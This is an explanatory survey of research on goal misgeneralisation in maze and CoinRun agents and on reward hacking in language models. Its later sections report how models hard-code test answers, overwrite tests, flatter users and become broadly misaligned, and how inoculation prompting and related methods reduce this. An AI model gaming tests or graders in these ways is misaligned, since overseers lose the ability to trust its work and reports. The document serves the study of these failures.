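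Shah and colleagues agree that goal misgeneralisation is a failure of robustness, but they treat it as a specific kind in which the system remains competent. Langosco and colleagues argue that the distinction matters because an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent one can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. This argument concerns more capable systems than the ones they tested, such as a mouse that does no damage by going to the wrong corner.

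The essay *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* raises the different objection that the word suggests the system first had the right concept and then extended it wrongly. Primates that invented condoms had never been pursuing a concept of reproductive fitness, so they did not misgeneralise one. The essay also argues that the term confuses two cases. An AI trained to make people happy might pursue a mistaken concept of happiness, or it might have a mixture of unrelated goals that happened to make people happy during training.

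One reply in the essay's discussion is that "mis" refers to what the programmer wanted, as when a programmer says software behaved incorrectly. Another is that the term describes a *behavioural goal*, which an observer attributes to a system to predict what it will do, without any claim about what is inside it. A researcher on the 2022 paper also replied that the mistaken concept of happiness would be reward misspecification if the training reward approved of the results. The same researcher called the paper's definition flawed, partly because it extends the reward function to situations outside training, but did not know of a better one.

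If goals are a tool for prediction, they should predict behaviour well. For CoinRun they did, since "move right" and "go to the wall" gave different predictions for the permeable wall, and the agent's behaviour clearly matched one of them. The maze agent is more complicated. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in a 5-by-5 area in the top right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so "go to the corner" would have been a poor description of this agent.

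Mini and colleagues used three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, to predict whether the agent would go for the cheese, and were right 82.4% of the time. Even after they accounted for the number of steps to the cheese, the agent was more likely to go for it when it was closer in a straight line. They concluded that the network had several goals and that the maze influenced which one it pursued.

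They also examined a layer of the network with 128 channels, each a grid of numbers corresponding to places in the maze. Eleven of the channels tracked the cheese's position. Replacing their values with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Increasing one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. This is evidence that the network itself represented the cheese as a place to go, and that this goal was not only an observer's description of the agent's behaviour. But the agent sometimes ignored the edited location, as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

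The objection is strongest against regret training, whose guarantee does not depend on goals. The proof uses only returns and would apply equally to an agent that failed for lack of skill. Describing an agent's goal helps more with deciding what to test, because a designer who suspects that a mouse is heading for the corner knows to move the cheese. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether such behaviour can be predicted from how an agent was trained, using more than 100 training procedures and 250 new environments.

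## What agents pursue when the goal input does not settle it

A separate goal input, which the coin and maze agents lacked, helps only with goals that designers can specify through it. In 2023, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied agents in a simple environment where a designer could request only some of the possible goals this way. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain why the agents chose some over others.

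One proposed explanation is *implicit goal conditioning*, in which subtle features of the surroundings determine which goal the agent pursues. A goal-conditioned policy is meant to change its behaviour when the goal input g changes, but an implicitly conditioned one also changes its behaviour when some detail of the state changes, even if that detail is irrelevant to the task.

Suppose the delivery robot has buttons for cell 1, cell 5 and "other". In training, every "other" parcel belonged on a red mat, and a lamp always stood on the mat. After training, someone moves the lamp to a different cell, and the robot takes 60% of "other" parcels to the mat and 40% to the lamp. This split could be random, or it could depend on something like the lighting. Suppose half the trips take place in bright light and half in dim light, and the robot chooses the mat on 90% of the bright trips and 30% of the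 dim ones. Always predicting "mat" is then right 60% of the time, while predicting "mat" in bright light and "lamp" in dim light is right 80% of the time. The light works as a goal input that nobody designed, and a designer who tested the robot only in bright light would see few trips to the lamp.

Mini and colleagues predicted their maze network's choices from three distances, making nearly two-fifths fewer errors than an observer who always predicted "cheese". The pattern was mostly the same in more than a dozen networks with different training regions. The remaining errors might come from unmeasured features or from chance, as might the choices that Dorn, Alex and Krueger could not explain.

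### Yellow or line-shaped?

In another version of the maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a random place each time. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Going to the yellow object and going to the line had earned the same reward throughout training. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to cross the red line to get there. This is goal misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted the agent to reach the line rather than the yellow object.

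Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent often could not see the red line in this test, so it could hardly choose it. The program shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, this made the line invisible about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time.

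They therefore built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 cells, with no dead ends and with objects that stayed visible. One training run took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. The first 100 learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their *random seed*, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original test. But when a green line replaced the red one, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

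The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek give starts from how a computer stores colour. Each pixel has three numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green:

| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

An agent can find the yellow line using either the red or the green channel, and either works perfectly in training. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green channel can't see a red line, so it will go to the yellow gem. An agent that uses only the red channel can't see a green line. So which object an agent prefers depends partly on which channel it happened to learn from.

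To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds. The strength of an agent's preference for green lines over red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for yellow gems over red lines. Channels therefore explain much of the behaviour, but shape probably matters too. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that uses only this channel and reliably picks the line must be responding to something other than brightness, most likely shape.

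One result fits neither explanation well. A red line on a black background appears in only one colour channel, so agents trained on it had to use that channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralisation, but when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half went for each, which they say they cannot explain.

They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, a designer who trains 100 agents has about an 18% chance of seeing one.

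### Goals left over from earlier training

A designer can't predict what an agent trained with a given seed will do, but can choose its training tasks and their order. Brown and Young (2026) studied the effect of these choices in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved through random 8-by-8 mazes, each containing one goal object. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave −0.1. The object had one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring), giving 12 possible goals.

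They trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each of the eight red or black goals. This produced 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108. They left the blue goals out of the second stage because these would have duplicated the red ones in a different colour channel.

For the tests, they added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any. Nothing in training had required the agents to choose consistently between objects. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players:

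P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If A scores 100 points more than B, the agent should reach A first 64% of the time. If B also scores 100 more than C, the agent should choose A over C 76% of the time. Such scores could not fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted scores to three-quarters of each agent's pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. Leaving out near-ties, 89.7% of these predictions were correct. This figure covers a larger set of nearly 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

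Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross, for example, preferred crosses to red objects. One exception was the agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

This seems to contradict the preference for yellow gems over red lines. Visibility may explain part of the difference, since each cell in these mazes was 16 pixels wide, while in the largest mazes of the original test a whole object could shrink to a few pixels. But shapes were also visible in the simplified maze of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, where most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line. Both groups used convolutional networks, which process images in small patches, so network type alone can't explain the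 difference. Neither result establishes a general preference for colour or shape.

Goals from the first stage often persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. An agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross preferred red more than before, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. This makes sense because an agent that already goes to red objects earns most of the reward without learning anything about crosses.

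### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young wanted to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. An object's description, φ, is a list with a 1 for each feature it has, such as "red" and "cross", and a 0 for every other feature. Its value to the agent is

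v = φ · Sw

where S is a table, the same for every agent, that sets how fast agents learn to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is

Π = e^v / (1 + e^v)

The simulated training then changes w to increase

J = Π + τ × h(Π), where h(Π) = −Π ln Π − (1 − Π) ln(1 − Π)

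The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is largest when Π is one half, so it stops the agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and τ sets its strength. The method works as follows:

1. Give all ten numbers in w the same starting value.
2. Compute v and Π for the first goal.
3. Change w slightly in the direction that increases J fastest, and repeat for 100 steps.
4. If there is a second stage, continue from the resulting w with the second goal.
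5. Predict the agent's choice between objects a and b. The probability of reaching a is e^(v_a) / (1 + e^(v_a) + e^(v_b)), and the 1 stands for reaching neither.
6. Compare the predictions with the real agents' choices, adjust S, τ and the starting value, and repeat.

When the training maze has no second object, the slope of J with respect to the goal's value v is (1 − τv) × Π × (1 − Π). This slope is zero at v = 1/τ, so training stops changing w once v reaches 1/τ.

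For example, if τ is 0.5, training continues until the goal is worth 2. Suppose that every feature's value starts at 0, that training on one feature doesn't affect the others, and that agents learn to value crosses four times as fast as red or diamonds. Training on a red cross then adds 0.4 to red and 1.6 to crosses. If the agent trains on a red diamond first, red and diamonds each rise to 1. A red cross is then already worth 1, so training on it next adds only 0.2 to red and 0.8 to crosses.

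| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

In the second row, diamonds keep their value, red becomes stronger, and crosses gain only half as much as they would without the first stage. The order matters too. Given a choice between a blue cross and a blue diamond, where blue is worth 0, the agent in the second row reaches the diamond 46% of the time and the cross 37%. The agent in the third row reaches the cross 61% of the time and the diamond 27%.

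Brown and Young fitted learning speeds of 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. These speeds agree with the exception above, since the agent trained on a red diamond would learn to value red faster than diamonds.

The method correctly predicted which object an agent reached more often in 87.7% of pairs that were not near-ties. The figure fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young rescaled the results to exclude episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the agents they used to fit the method's 57 parameters. But on training histories not used in the fit, the method's error (how far its predicted probabilities are from the observed ones) rose only from 0.151 to 0.153. Random guessing gives an error of 0.368, and no method that adds up a separate value for each feature could get below 0.125.

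When the method was fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages with an error of 0.185. A version that used only the last stage had an error of 0.264. However, when fitted to all the data, a version that treated both stages as simultaneous did nearly as well as the full method, so the order of training had a small effect on average.

Brown and Young tested one learning algorithm and one network design on one kind of maze, with at most two stages. They also trained each agent with a single seed. Averaging over many training histories reduces this problem for the general patterns, but not for individual cases such as the red-diamond agent, whose preference for red might change with another seed.

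### Is there always a second task?

*Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, a 2023 master's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, argues that goal misgeneralisation always involves at least two tasks, because an agent can't pursue the wrong goal unless there is another goal to pursue. It proposes a definition that makes both tasks explicit. Suppose an agent has learned to do task c₁ in training. It misgeneralises if c₁ and some other task c₂ can both occur in testing, and

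E[M(c₂) | π, c₁] > E[M(c₁) | π, c₁]

Here M(c) measures success at task c, and both averages describe the agent's behavior when its assigned task is c₁. In the maze with the red line and the yellow gem, let c₁ be "go to the line" and c₂ be "go to the yellow object". The agent succeeded at c₂ 89% of the time and at c₁ at most 11% of the time, so it meets the definition. This definition is easier to check than Langosco and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices because it requires only success rates.

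The formula is too broad, though. Suppose a robot carries coffee from the kitchen to an office and spills it on three trips out of ten. If "leave the kitchen" is also one of the tasks, the robot succeeds at that every time but delivers the coffee only 70% of the time. The formula would classify the spills as goal misgeneralisation rather than a lack of skill. The definition needs a further condition, such as excluding any task that the agent must complete on the way to the assigned one.

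The claim that there are always two tasks is also weaker than it sounds. The second task may exist only in an observer's explanation of the agent's behaviour, and the agent may never have trained on it or received it as a goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous when two goals lead to the same behaviour there but different behaviour elsewhere, and proves that training in such an environment may result in goal misgeneralisation. Like the theorem behind minimax regret training, this result establishes a possibility but does not estimate how often it happens.

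### Do words lose less than rewards?

The thesis recommends describing tasks in words, because it expects language to lose less information about the task than a reward does. It measures information by *entropy*, the average uncertainty about something unknown:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A choice between two equally likely tasks has an entropy of 1 bit. If N is the intended task, L is its description in language and R is its expression as a reward, the thesis expects that, for the same engineering effort,

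H(R) < H(L) ≤ H(N)

The paper argues for this ordering but doesn't prove it. Its reasons are that a reward is a single number, whereas a sentence can combine words for many properties, and that people find sentences easier to write.

Suppose the designer wants either "go to the line" or "go to the yellow object", with equal probability. If every training maze contains only a yellow line, the two tasks produce identical rewards, so the rewards give no information about which task the designer wants. Either sentence would provide the one bit needed to identify it. This supports the thesis only for such mazes, because adding some with a red line and a yellow gem would make the rewards differ between the tasks. A careless sentence can also leave the task ambiguous, since "go to the yellow line" fits both.

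The entropy of the sentence, H(L), is also the wrong measure for this purpose. If people phrase each of the two tasks in four equally common ways, there are eight possible sentences, with an entropy of 3 bits. The task has an entropy of only 1 bit, so H(L) ≤ H(N) is false here. The two extra bits concern only the wording. A better measure is H(N | L), the uncertainty about the task that remains after someone hears the sentence, which is 0 in this example.

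Even a precise description helps only if the agent uses it. The reward in CoinRun identified the coin exactly, but the agent still learned to run right. Agents can also learn unintended meanings for words. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) describes an instruction-following agent that learned made-up words such as "dax", each of which always referred to objects of one colour and one shape. The agent tended to treat these words as names of colours, even though it also learned equal numbers of ordinary colour and shape words. Infants tend to assume that a new word refers to an object's shape, so a person and this agent could learn different meanings from the same examples.

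The entropy argument leaves out an advantage of language. A model trained on large amounts of text has seen "yellow" and "line" separately many times, so it may be able to distinguish them even if its maze training never separates them. This advantage seems real but incomplete, since the learned judges that accepted the wrong object in robot videos also had such training.

### From mazes to larger systems

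Brown and Young study mazes because advanced AI systems also go through several stages of training. Their experiments show that a correct reward in the last stage doesn't necessarily erase goals from earlier ones, but not how often this happens in a language model or which goals would persist. Their method depends on describing every object by a short list of features they chose, and no comparable list exists for everything an assistant might pursue.

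Random seeds may also affect other kinds of models. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite earlier work in which language models retrained with different seeds showed different biases, including some outliers. They warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may not hold after retraining, but consider it infeasible to repeat their experiment on the most advanced models. They also acknowledge that their maze may have been too simple for agents to learn a general idea of shape.

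Developers can still apply the same kind of test to larger systems by separating features that always occurred together in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether a self-driving car would act differently in a place where school buses are red instead of yellow. A developer could test this in simulation by showing the car a red school bus and a yellow van, and repeat the test on several versions of its network trained with different seeds.

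## Language models trained with instructions that ask for a bad behaviour

Unlike the maze agents, which learned unintended goals from a correct reward, a language model that learns to write code can have a clear goal but a faulty reward. The goal g is its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. The reward comes from a *grader*, often a program that runs tests on the code. *Reward hacking* means earning the reward through a flaw in the grader without doing the task.

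### One grader, two instructions

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. The grader runs a single test, which checks that the function returns 9 for the list 3, 9, 4. A general solution compares the numbers, while a hard-coded one returns 9 for every list.

| Instruction | Code | Correct reward | Reward from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a general solution | Compares the numbers | 1 | 1 |
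| Write a general solution | Always returns 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Just make this test pass | Compares the numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Just make this test pass | Always returns 9 | 1 | 1 |

The grader's only mistake is rewarding hard-coded code when the instruction was to write a general solution, which happens because its reward doesn't depend on the instruction. Adding hidden tests with other lists would fix this, but good tests can take a lot of work, and for harder tasks nobody may know how to write them. In the table, the grader scores both pieces of code correctly under "just make this test pass", so a developer who can't correct the reward could change the instruction instead.

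### Changing the instruction to fit the reward

Two papers proposed this in October 2025 under the same name, *inoculation prompting*. One is by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and the other by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. The method has three steps:

1. Add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts.
2. Train the model as usual.
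3. Leave the request out when people use the model.

Wichers and colleagues describe this as changing the instructions to match the "oversight", their term for the reward or other training signal. Neither paper discusses goal-conditioned rewards, but in those terms the method makes the reward correct for the stated goal by changing the goal. The stated goal then no longer identifies the intended task, since the developer wants general solutions but asks for hard-coded ones. Whether this works depends on the third question from the corridor example, which is whether the model learns to use the goal as intended. If the model treats requests for hard-coded solutions and requests for general ones as different goals, it can learn to hard-code in response to the first and still write general solutions in response to the second.

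Training on the changed prompts gives no direct evidence about what to do under the original instruction. The universal value function had a similar problem with goals in the room from which no training goals were drawn. A language model has an advantage because it has already learned from ordinary text what both instructions mean.

Inoculation also resembles hindsight relabelling, because code that fails as a general solution counts as a success at passing the test. Wichers and colleagues cite hindsight experience replay among related methods. Inoculation is cruder because it adds the same request to every example, whether or not the answer shows the behaviour.

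### Four kinds of flawed training data

Both papers tested the idea with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of answers. It has no grader, so the flawed answers stand in for answers a faulty grader would have rewarded.

In their coding experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, on Python problems that each came with one visible test. Every training answer hard-coded the value the test expected. The inoculated prompts included an instruction to do this, for example to write code that works on the given test and fails on all other inputs. They then gave the model new problems without the instruction and ran its code on the visible test and two hidden ones.

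Models trained with the request solved more problems and hard-coded less than models trained without it. With two of the four versions of the request, the model solved more problems than it had before training, although none of its training answers was a real solution. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions. All four versions worked better than training on the unchanged prompts and adding a safety instruction only when the model was used. Requests unrelated to hacking, such as a ban on C#, did much worse.

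Another experiment used restaurant reviews with scores from 0 to 4. In training, reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and the rest had 0, 1 or 2. A model could therefore use ambiance as a shortcut, much as the delivery robot used the colour of its parcel. The test reviews had the opposite pattern. When the training prompt included a statement that reviews in the ambiance category score higher, the model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost because of the shortcut. Naming a different category, such as food, worked much worse.

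The exact wording can matter a lot. A third model was trained on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed the right answer, so it learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this tendency, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt far less effective. Prompts that asked for praise led to a model that praised users less but agreed with their mistakes at least as often as before.

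The fourth experiment trained a model on persuasive but abusive replies from an online debating forum. Four of the five inoculation prompts reduced harassment compared with the safety instruction alone. The prompt that failed described the behaviour only indirectly, as a reply that would "trigger a moderation API".

In two of the six models tested, inoculation made the model more likely to show the bad behaviour when someone asked for it. Preliminary experiments on the coding and forum tasks also suggested that the protection may weaken as training goes on.

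### Spanish in capital letters

Tan and colleagues tested how selective inoculation can be. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals, it later answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

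They then studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may express hostility to people in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers used three sets of training data: insecure code, reward hacking, and unusual tastes in art and music, which are harmless but also led to wider misbehaviour. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this misbehaviour in all three cases.

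Without the prompt, the models still wrote insecure code, hacked rewards or stated odd preferences. Tan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the prompt described general malice rather than these specific behaviours. A developer who wants to stop reward hacking itself therefore needs a prompt that describes reward hacking.

### Why asking for the behaviour may prevent it

Tan and colleagues propose that asking for the bad behaviour in the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising to the model. Fine-tuning changes a model more when the probability it gave the training answer, p, is low. With only two possible answers, the push on the model's preference is 1 − p. If the model gives hard-coded code a probability of 0.01 under an ordinary prompt, the push is 0.99. If the request raises the probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1. The model can then fit the data by following the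 prompt, with little change to its behaviour elsewhere.

One of their experiments supports this. They first trained a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to the prompts in this second stage suppressed Spanish about as well as explicitly asking for Spanish. Because "You are Bob" doesn't mention Spanish, it can only have worked through what the model had learned about Bob. "You are Alice" also suppressed capitals, but less strongly than an explicit request.

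Wichers and colleagues put a similar idea into a formula. Let T* be how strongly the training data show a behaviour, and T_s how strongly the untrained model shows it when the prompt includes the request. Training under that prompt moves the behaviour from T_s to T*. If a share k of this change carries over to ordinary prompts, then

change under ordinary prompts = k × (T* − T_s)

Suppose all the training answers are hard-coded (T* = 100%), the untrained model never hard-codes unprompted, and k = 1. If the request already makes the untrained model hard-code 80% of the time, the change is only 20 points. If the request has no effect on the untrained model, the change is 100 points.

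Developers can choose a request with little compute by trying several on the untrained model and using the one that produces the most bad behaviour. In four of five cases, requests that produced the behaviour more strongly also tended to protect against it better, with correlation coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. In separate tests on traits such as playfulness and brevity, k was usually close to 1.

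The formula also predicts when inoculation will hold back a wanted trait. Suppose the training answers rate 80 for empathy and the untrained model rates 50. If a request for playful answers raises the untrained model's empathy to 70, training adds only 10 points, and the model ends at 60 instead of 80. Wichers and colleagues saw this pattern when they tried to teach GPT-4.1 mini empathy without playfulness. Inoculating against playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy. Inoculating against brevity, by contrast, barely reduced the playfulness they wanted to teach.

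The fifth case is a problem for this account. None of the requests made the untrained Qwen 2 model hard-code, so the formula predicts no protection, yet inoculation worked. The model had no earlier training in following instructions, so it may have learned to follow the request early in this training. Alternatively, the request may not have needed to produce the behaviour for inoculation to work.

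### Any fixed prompt might do some of this

A model can learn to show a behaviour only when a particular sentence is present, whatever the sentence means. If every French answer in training follows the sentence "Venus is a planet", the model may answer in French less often without it. An inoculation prompt is also a fixed sentence that is removed after training, so it could suppress a behaviour in the same way.

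*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) describes earlier work arguing that part of inoculation's apparent success comes from this change of prompt. If so, wanted traits should also fade, because they depended on the same sentence. This sometimes happens. When Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against responding in Spanish, it also learned the wanted trait, writing in capitals, less reliably, and they could not explain why.

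It can't be the whole explanation, because the meaning of the prompt makes a large difference. The ban on C# was also a fixed sentence, but it protected much less than a request for hard-coding. Tan and colleagues also compared two long, nearly identical prompts that described a model that writes code. Only the one that mentioned frequent subtle errors prevented the wider misbehaviour. How much each factor contributes probably varies by task.

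### Reward hacking in production training

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer chooses the bad answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may find the hack by itself. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, studied this in Anthropic's production training in late 2025. Learning to hack rewards led to wider misaligned behaviour, similar to the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

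Riché and colleagues report that this wider misalignment fell by 75–90% when the training prompt presented the hack as acceptable. Tan and colleagues' explanation for emergent misalignment is that a model that hacks against its instructions learns to be the kind of assistant that acts with bad intent. If the instructions allow the hack, the same code is no longer evidence of bad intent. The 75–90% figure covers only the wider misalignment, so it does not show that the model stopped hacking.

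Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic later used the method in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup protection for Claude Mythos Preview.

In reinforcement learning, the request also affects which answers the model tries. Suppose a model given an ordinary prompt solves 20% of problems properly and hard-codes 10%. A third of the answers the grader rewards are then hacks. If a request for hard-coding changes these figures to 10% and 70%, hacks make up seven-eighths of the rewarded answers. The model gets less practice at real solutions, and if the request only partly prevents hacking from spreading to ordinary use, more of it may spread.

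*Recontextualisation*, a variant that Africa and Holmes describe, avoids this by using two prompts. The model answers under a prompt that discourages the bad behaviour, and training then pairs that answer with a prompt that permits the behaviour. This is even closer to hindsight relabelling, since the model acts under one goal and learns under another.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, built two environments in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, learns to hack. In one, it can overwrite the tests that check its code. In the other, a medical conversation, it is rewarded partly for flattering the user. They compared inoculation with remedies that detect hacked attempts and act on them. The best remedies kept hacking from rising significantly and matched the performance of models trained without the loophole. But results varied between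 training runs, and Africa and Holmes describe the protection from inoculation in this work as only partial. Detectors can also miss hacks or penalise honest answers.

Inoculation also requires the developer to know the unwanted behaviour before training, which is harder when the model may discover an unexpected hack. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) tries to avoid this requirement. To preserve the model's representation of the task, its method penalises changes in how the model predicts the words of the prompt, but does not apply this penalty to the answers. On three tasks, the hacking rate stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training.

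### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

A model that behaves well under ordinary prompts may still misbehave under prompts that resemble its training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, first showed this for a simpler remedy, mixing bad training examples with good ones. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation, and it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When they told it to write its answers as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from at most 2.1% to 31.2%.

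The answer format had become a goal input that nobody designed, like the bright light that sent the delivery robot to the mat. Further training on good conversations did not reliably remove the effect, even with 10,000 examples. Dubiński and colleagues note a similar result in the Anthropic study, where the model was misaligned only in some contexts after further training on human feedback.

Inoculated models can still be misaligned under certain prompts. In experiments with insecure code, obvious lies and answers in the style of Hitler, inoculation removed the misalignment that ordinary questions revealed. The inoculation prompt brought it back, and so did harmless prompts with a similar form, even when their meaning was the opposite. Riché and colleagues found that prompts such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" and "You are a surprising, mysterious assistant" also brought back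 misalignment. A user's attempt to make the model safer could therefore make it misaligned.

The problem was smaller, but still present, when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested these conditions because reinforcement learning in production probably has both. They used supervised fine-tuning, however, so their results give only an indirect estimate of the risk in production reinforcement learning.

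### Adding clean examples

One reason for these failures is that an inoculated model's training data never pairs an ordinary prompt with the right answer. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, add some of these missing examples with a method called *stratified inoculation prompting*. It needs a small set of clean answers, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The method puts these answers under many prompts that don't ask for the bad behaviour, including prompts that forbid it, and keeps the inoculation prompt for all the other answers. In the coding example, this would mean adding some general solutions under "write a general solution". Like the blue parcels for cell 5, such examples distinguish the intended behaviour from the proxy.

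In the main experiments, clean answers made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of training. They tried six combinations of model and traits, such as teaching a model to give historical background but not dangerous advice about extreme sports. In all six, the unwanted trait appeared less than with ordinary inoculation when prompts didn't request it, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean answers with the inoculation prompt still attached helped less, so the choice of prompts accounts for part of the improvement.

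When bad answers were mistakenly sorted into the clean set, the unwanted trait came through much more often, but leaving clean answers under the inoculation prompt did little harm. A developer should therefore call an answer clean only when confident that it is. The researchers created the clean and bad answers themselves, so they have not tested how well a developer could sort real data, where subtle bad behaviour is easy to miss.

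A user can still get the behaviour by asking for it, which is not always a fault. If someone asks only for a test to pass, hard-coding the answer is correct, and a model that hard-codes only then is using its goal as intended. Dangerous medical advice is different because developers usually want to withhold it even from users who ask for it.

### Requests that users cannot type

Two other methods replace the English request with something the developer can remove. Riché and colleagues use an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. They first train one adapter to produce the unwanted behaviour, then freeze it and train a second adapter on the flawed data. Afterwards, they discard the first. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted behaviour during the second stage, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it.

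Adapters work even when no prompt can produce the behaviour. In one test, the training answers were in French written in a cipher that the model didn't know, and the researchers wanted it to learn the French but not the cipher. Adapters achieved this, whereas with inoculation prompting the model still learned the cipher. In three further tests with misleading prompts, the basic version of the adapter method introduced no new triggers but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Versions that kept more of the trait also let more triggers through. Over all nine tests, the margins of error were too wide to show how much better the adapters were.

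Africa and Holmes instead add a new token, the unit in which a model reads text, to the vocabulary and train it to represent the unwanted behaviour while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They then use the token as the inoculation prompt, alongside clean examples like those of Dymkiewicz and colleagues. The developer deletes the token before anyone uses the model, so no typed text can produce it.

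They repeated the hard-coding experiment on three larger models. The table shows how often each model hard-coded its answers to new problems, as a percentage, when the prompt asked for hard-coding and when it didn't.

| Model | No inoculation, asked | No inoculation, not asked | Stratified, asked | Stratified, not asked | Invented word, asked | Invented word, not asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
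| Qwen3.6 27B | 96.1 | 96.3 | 75.6 | 4.9 | 29.7 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.5 | 98.5 | 80.1 | 5.3 | 73.7 | 5.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 93.6 | 87.1 | 80.9 | 5.7 | 10.4 | 5.6 |

Without inoculation, the models hard-coded nearly every time, whatever the instruction. After stratified inoculation, they mostly hard-coded only when asked. The invented word made little difference for Gemma, which even before training had hard-coded 96.9% of the time when asked.

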